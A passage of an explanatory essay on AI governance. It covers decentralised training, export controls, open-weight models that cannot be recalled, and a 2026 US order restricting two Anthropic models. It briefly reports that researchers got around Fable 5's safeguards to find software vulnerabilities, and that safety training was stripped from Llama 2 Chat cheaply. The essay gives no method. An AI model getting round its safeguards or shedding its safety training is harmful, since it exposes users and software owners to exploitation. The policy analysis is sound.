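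No project had reached that stage when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and the main runs of 2026 didn't reach it either. Pluralis-8B depended on Pluralis's own machines, so an official who wanted to stop the run could have contacted the company. Covenant-72B was more open, but it used only about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

Chip controls would still matter if such runs grew. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods reduce the communication a run needs but not the number of chips it needs. For example, Covenant-72B's participants used data-centre GPUs that fall under export controls. Kryś and colleagues suggest focusing these controls more on memory speed and the links inside a server, which still matter when the links between servers are slow.

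Gaming GPUs are harder for regulators to deal with. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave consumer hardware alone, mainly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. They acknowledge that if people could train dangerous models on pooled gaming GPUs, governments would have to rely more on other tools. Kryś and colleagues recommend research into how society could withstand the spread of powerful AI, but they think governments may not need to intervene if community models stay well behind the frontier and defences keep up.

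Transformer headlined its article "Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet", and the "yet" referred mostly to reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across sites. INTELLECT-2 confirmed that it is easier a few months later, but Prime Intellect chose a central installation for its next model, and the largest companies are still planning bigger campuses. The article's conclusion still holds at the end of 2026, because the largest training runs over the internet are thousands of times smaller than frontier runs.

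### Models that nobody can recall

Local inference already limits what regulators can do, as a US Commerce Department order helps to show. On June 12, 2026, the department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

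According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. By July 1 the government had lifted the restrictions and Fable 5 was widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of government-approved US organisations.

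Anthropic could comply within hours because both models were hosted services, so it only had to stop answering.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have stopped offering the file, and the government could have ordered American websites to remove it. But a copy on a laptop in Berlin would have kept working, because it wouldn't have relied on Anthropic's machines. It also would have had no way to check its user's nationality. Neither Anthropic nor the government would have had a complete list of the people with copies, and those people could have made more.

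The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably fix its safeguards after release either, since people who have a copy can ignore the new version. They can also remove the safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Regulators keep some influence over the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 is too big for personal hardware, so most people will use it through a company that runs it in a data centre, and a government can order companies in its jurisdiction to stop. Kryś and colleagues make the same point about anyone running a model on a large scale. But users don't need such a company to run a model that fits on a laptop.

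A regulator has to act before these models are released. The EU's power to evaluate them in advance is therefore more useful than its power to restrict them afterwards. Controlling hosted models can still give governments time. If laptop models trail the frontier by about five months, as recent test scores suggest, a government that restricts a dangerous ability in hosted models has roughly that long to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, before laptop models have the ability too.

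### Power over everyone's access

The June order also shows the danger of concentration. Customers around the world lost access to two models because of a decision they had no part in. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic also disputed the reason, saying that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It objected that one narrow flaw should not be grounds for "recalling" a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

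OpenAI was affected too. At the administration's request, it agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers for a time. For some weeks, US officials had a say in who could use the newest models from two leading developers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

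Sastry and colleagues warned of such power in 2024. Companies may try to use government controls against their competitors, and governments may use them to suppress dissent. If regulators could switch off chips remotely, hackers might learn to do it too. The paper discusses a speculative alternative in which several parties would have to approve the riskiest training runs. This would stop any one of them from acting alone, but would also give each a veto over new technology.

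Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could make people and countries less dependent on a few suppliers by letting them own models collectively. Participants could also train a model on private data, such as conversations or readings from their cars, without handing the data to a company. These benefits have mostly not been realised yet, since community models are far from competing with frontier models.

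Open-weight models offer more protection now because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, although developers and governments still influence which models are released. But a government can't both give its citizens models that nobody can take away and keep the ability to withdraw them in an emergency.

For hosted models, Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on the government's power, including court review, public reports and a yearly review of any thresholds. Such limits would make an order like the one in June easier to challenge. They would constrain the companies less, since a company could still withdraw a model, raise its price or refuse a customer for its own reasons.
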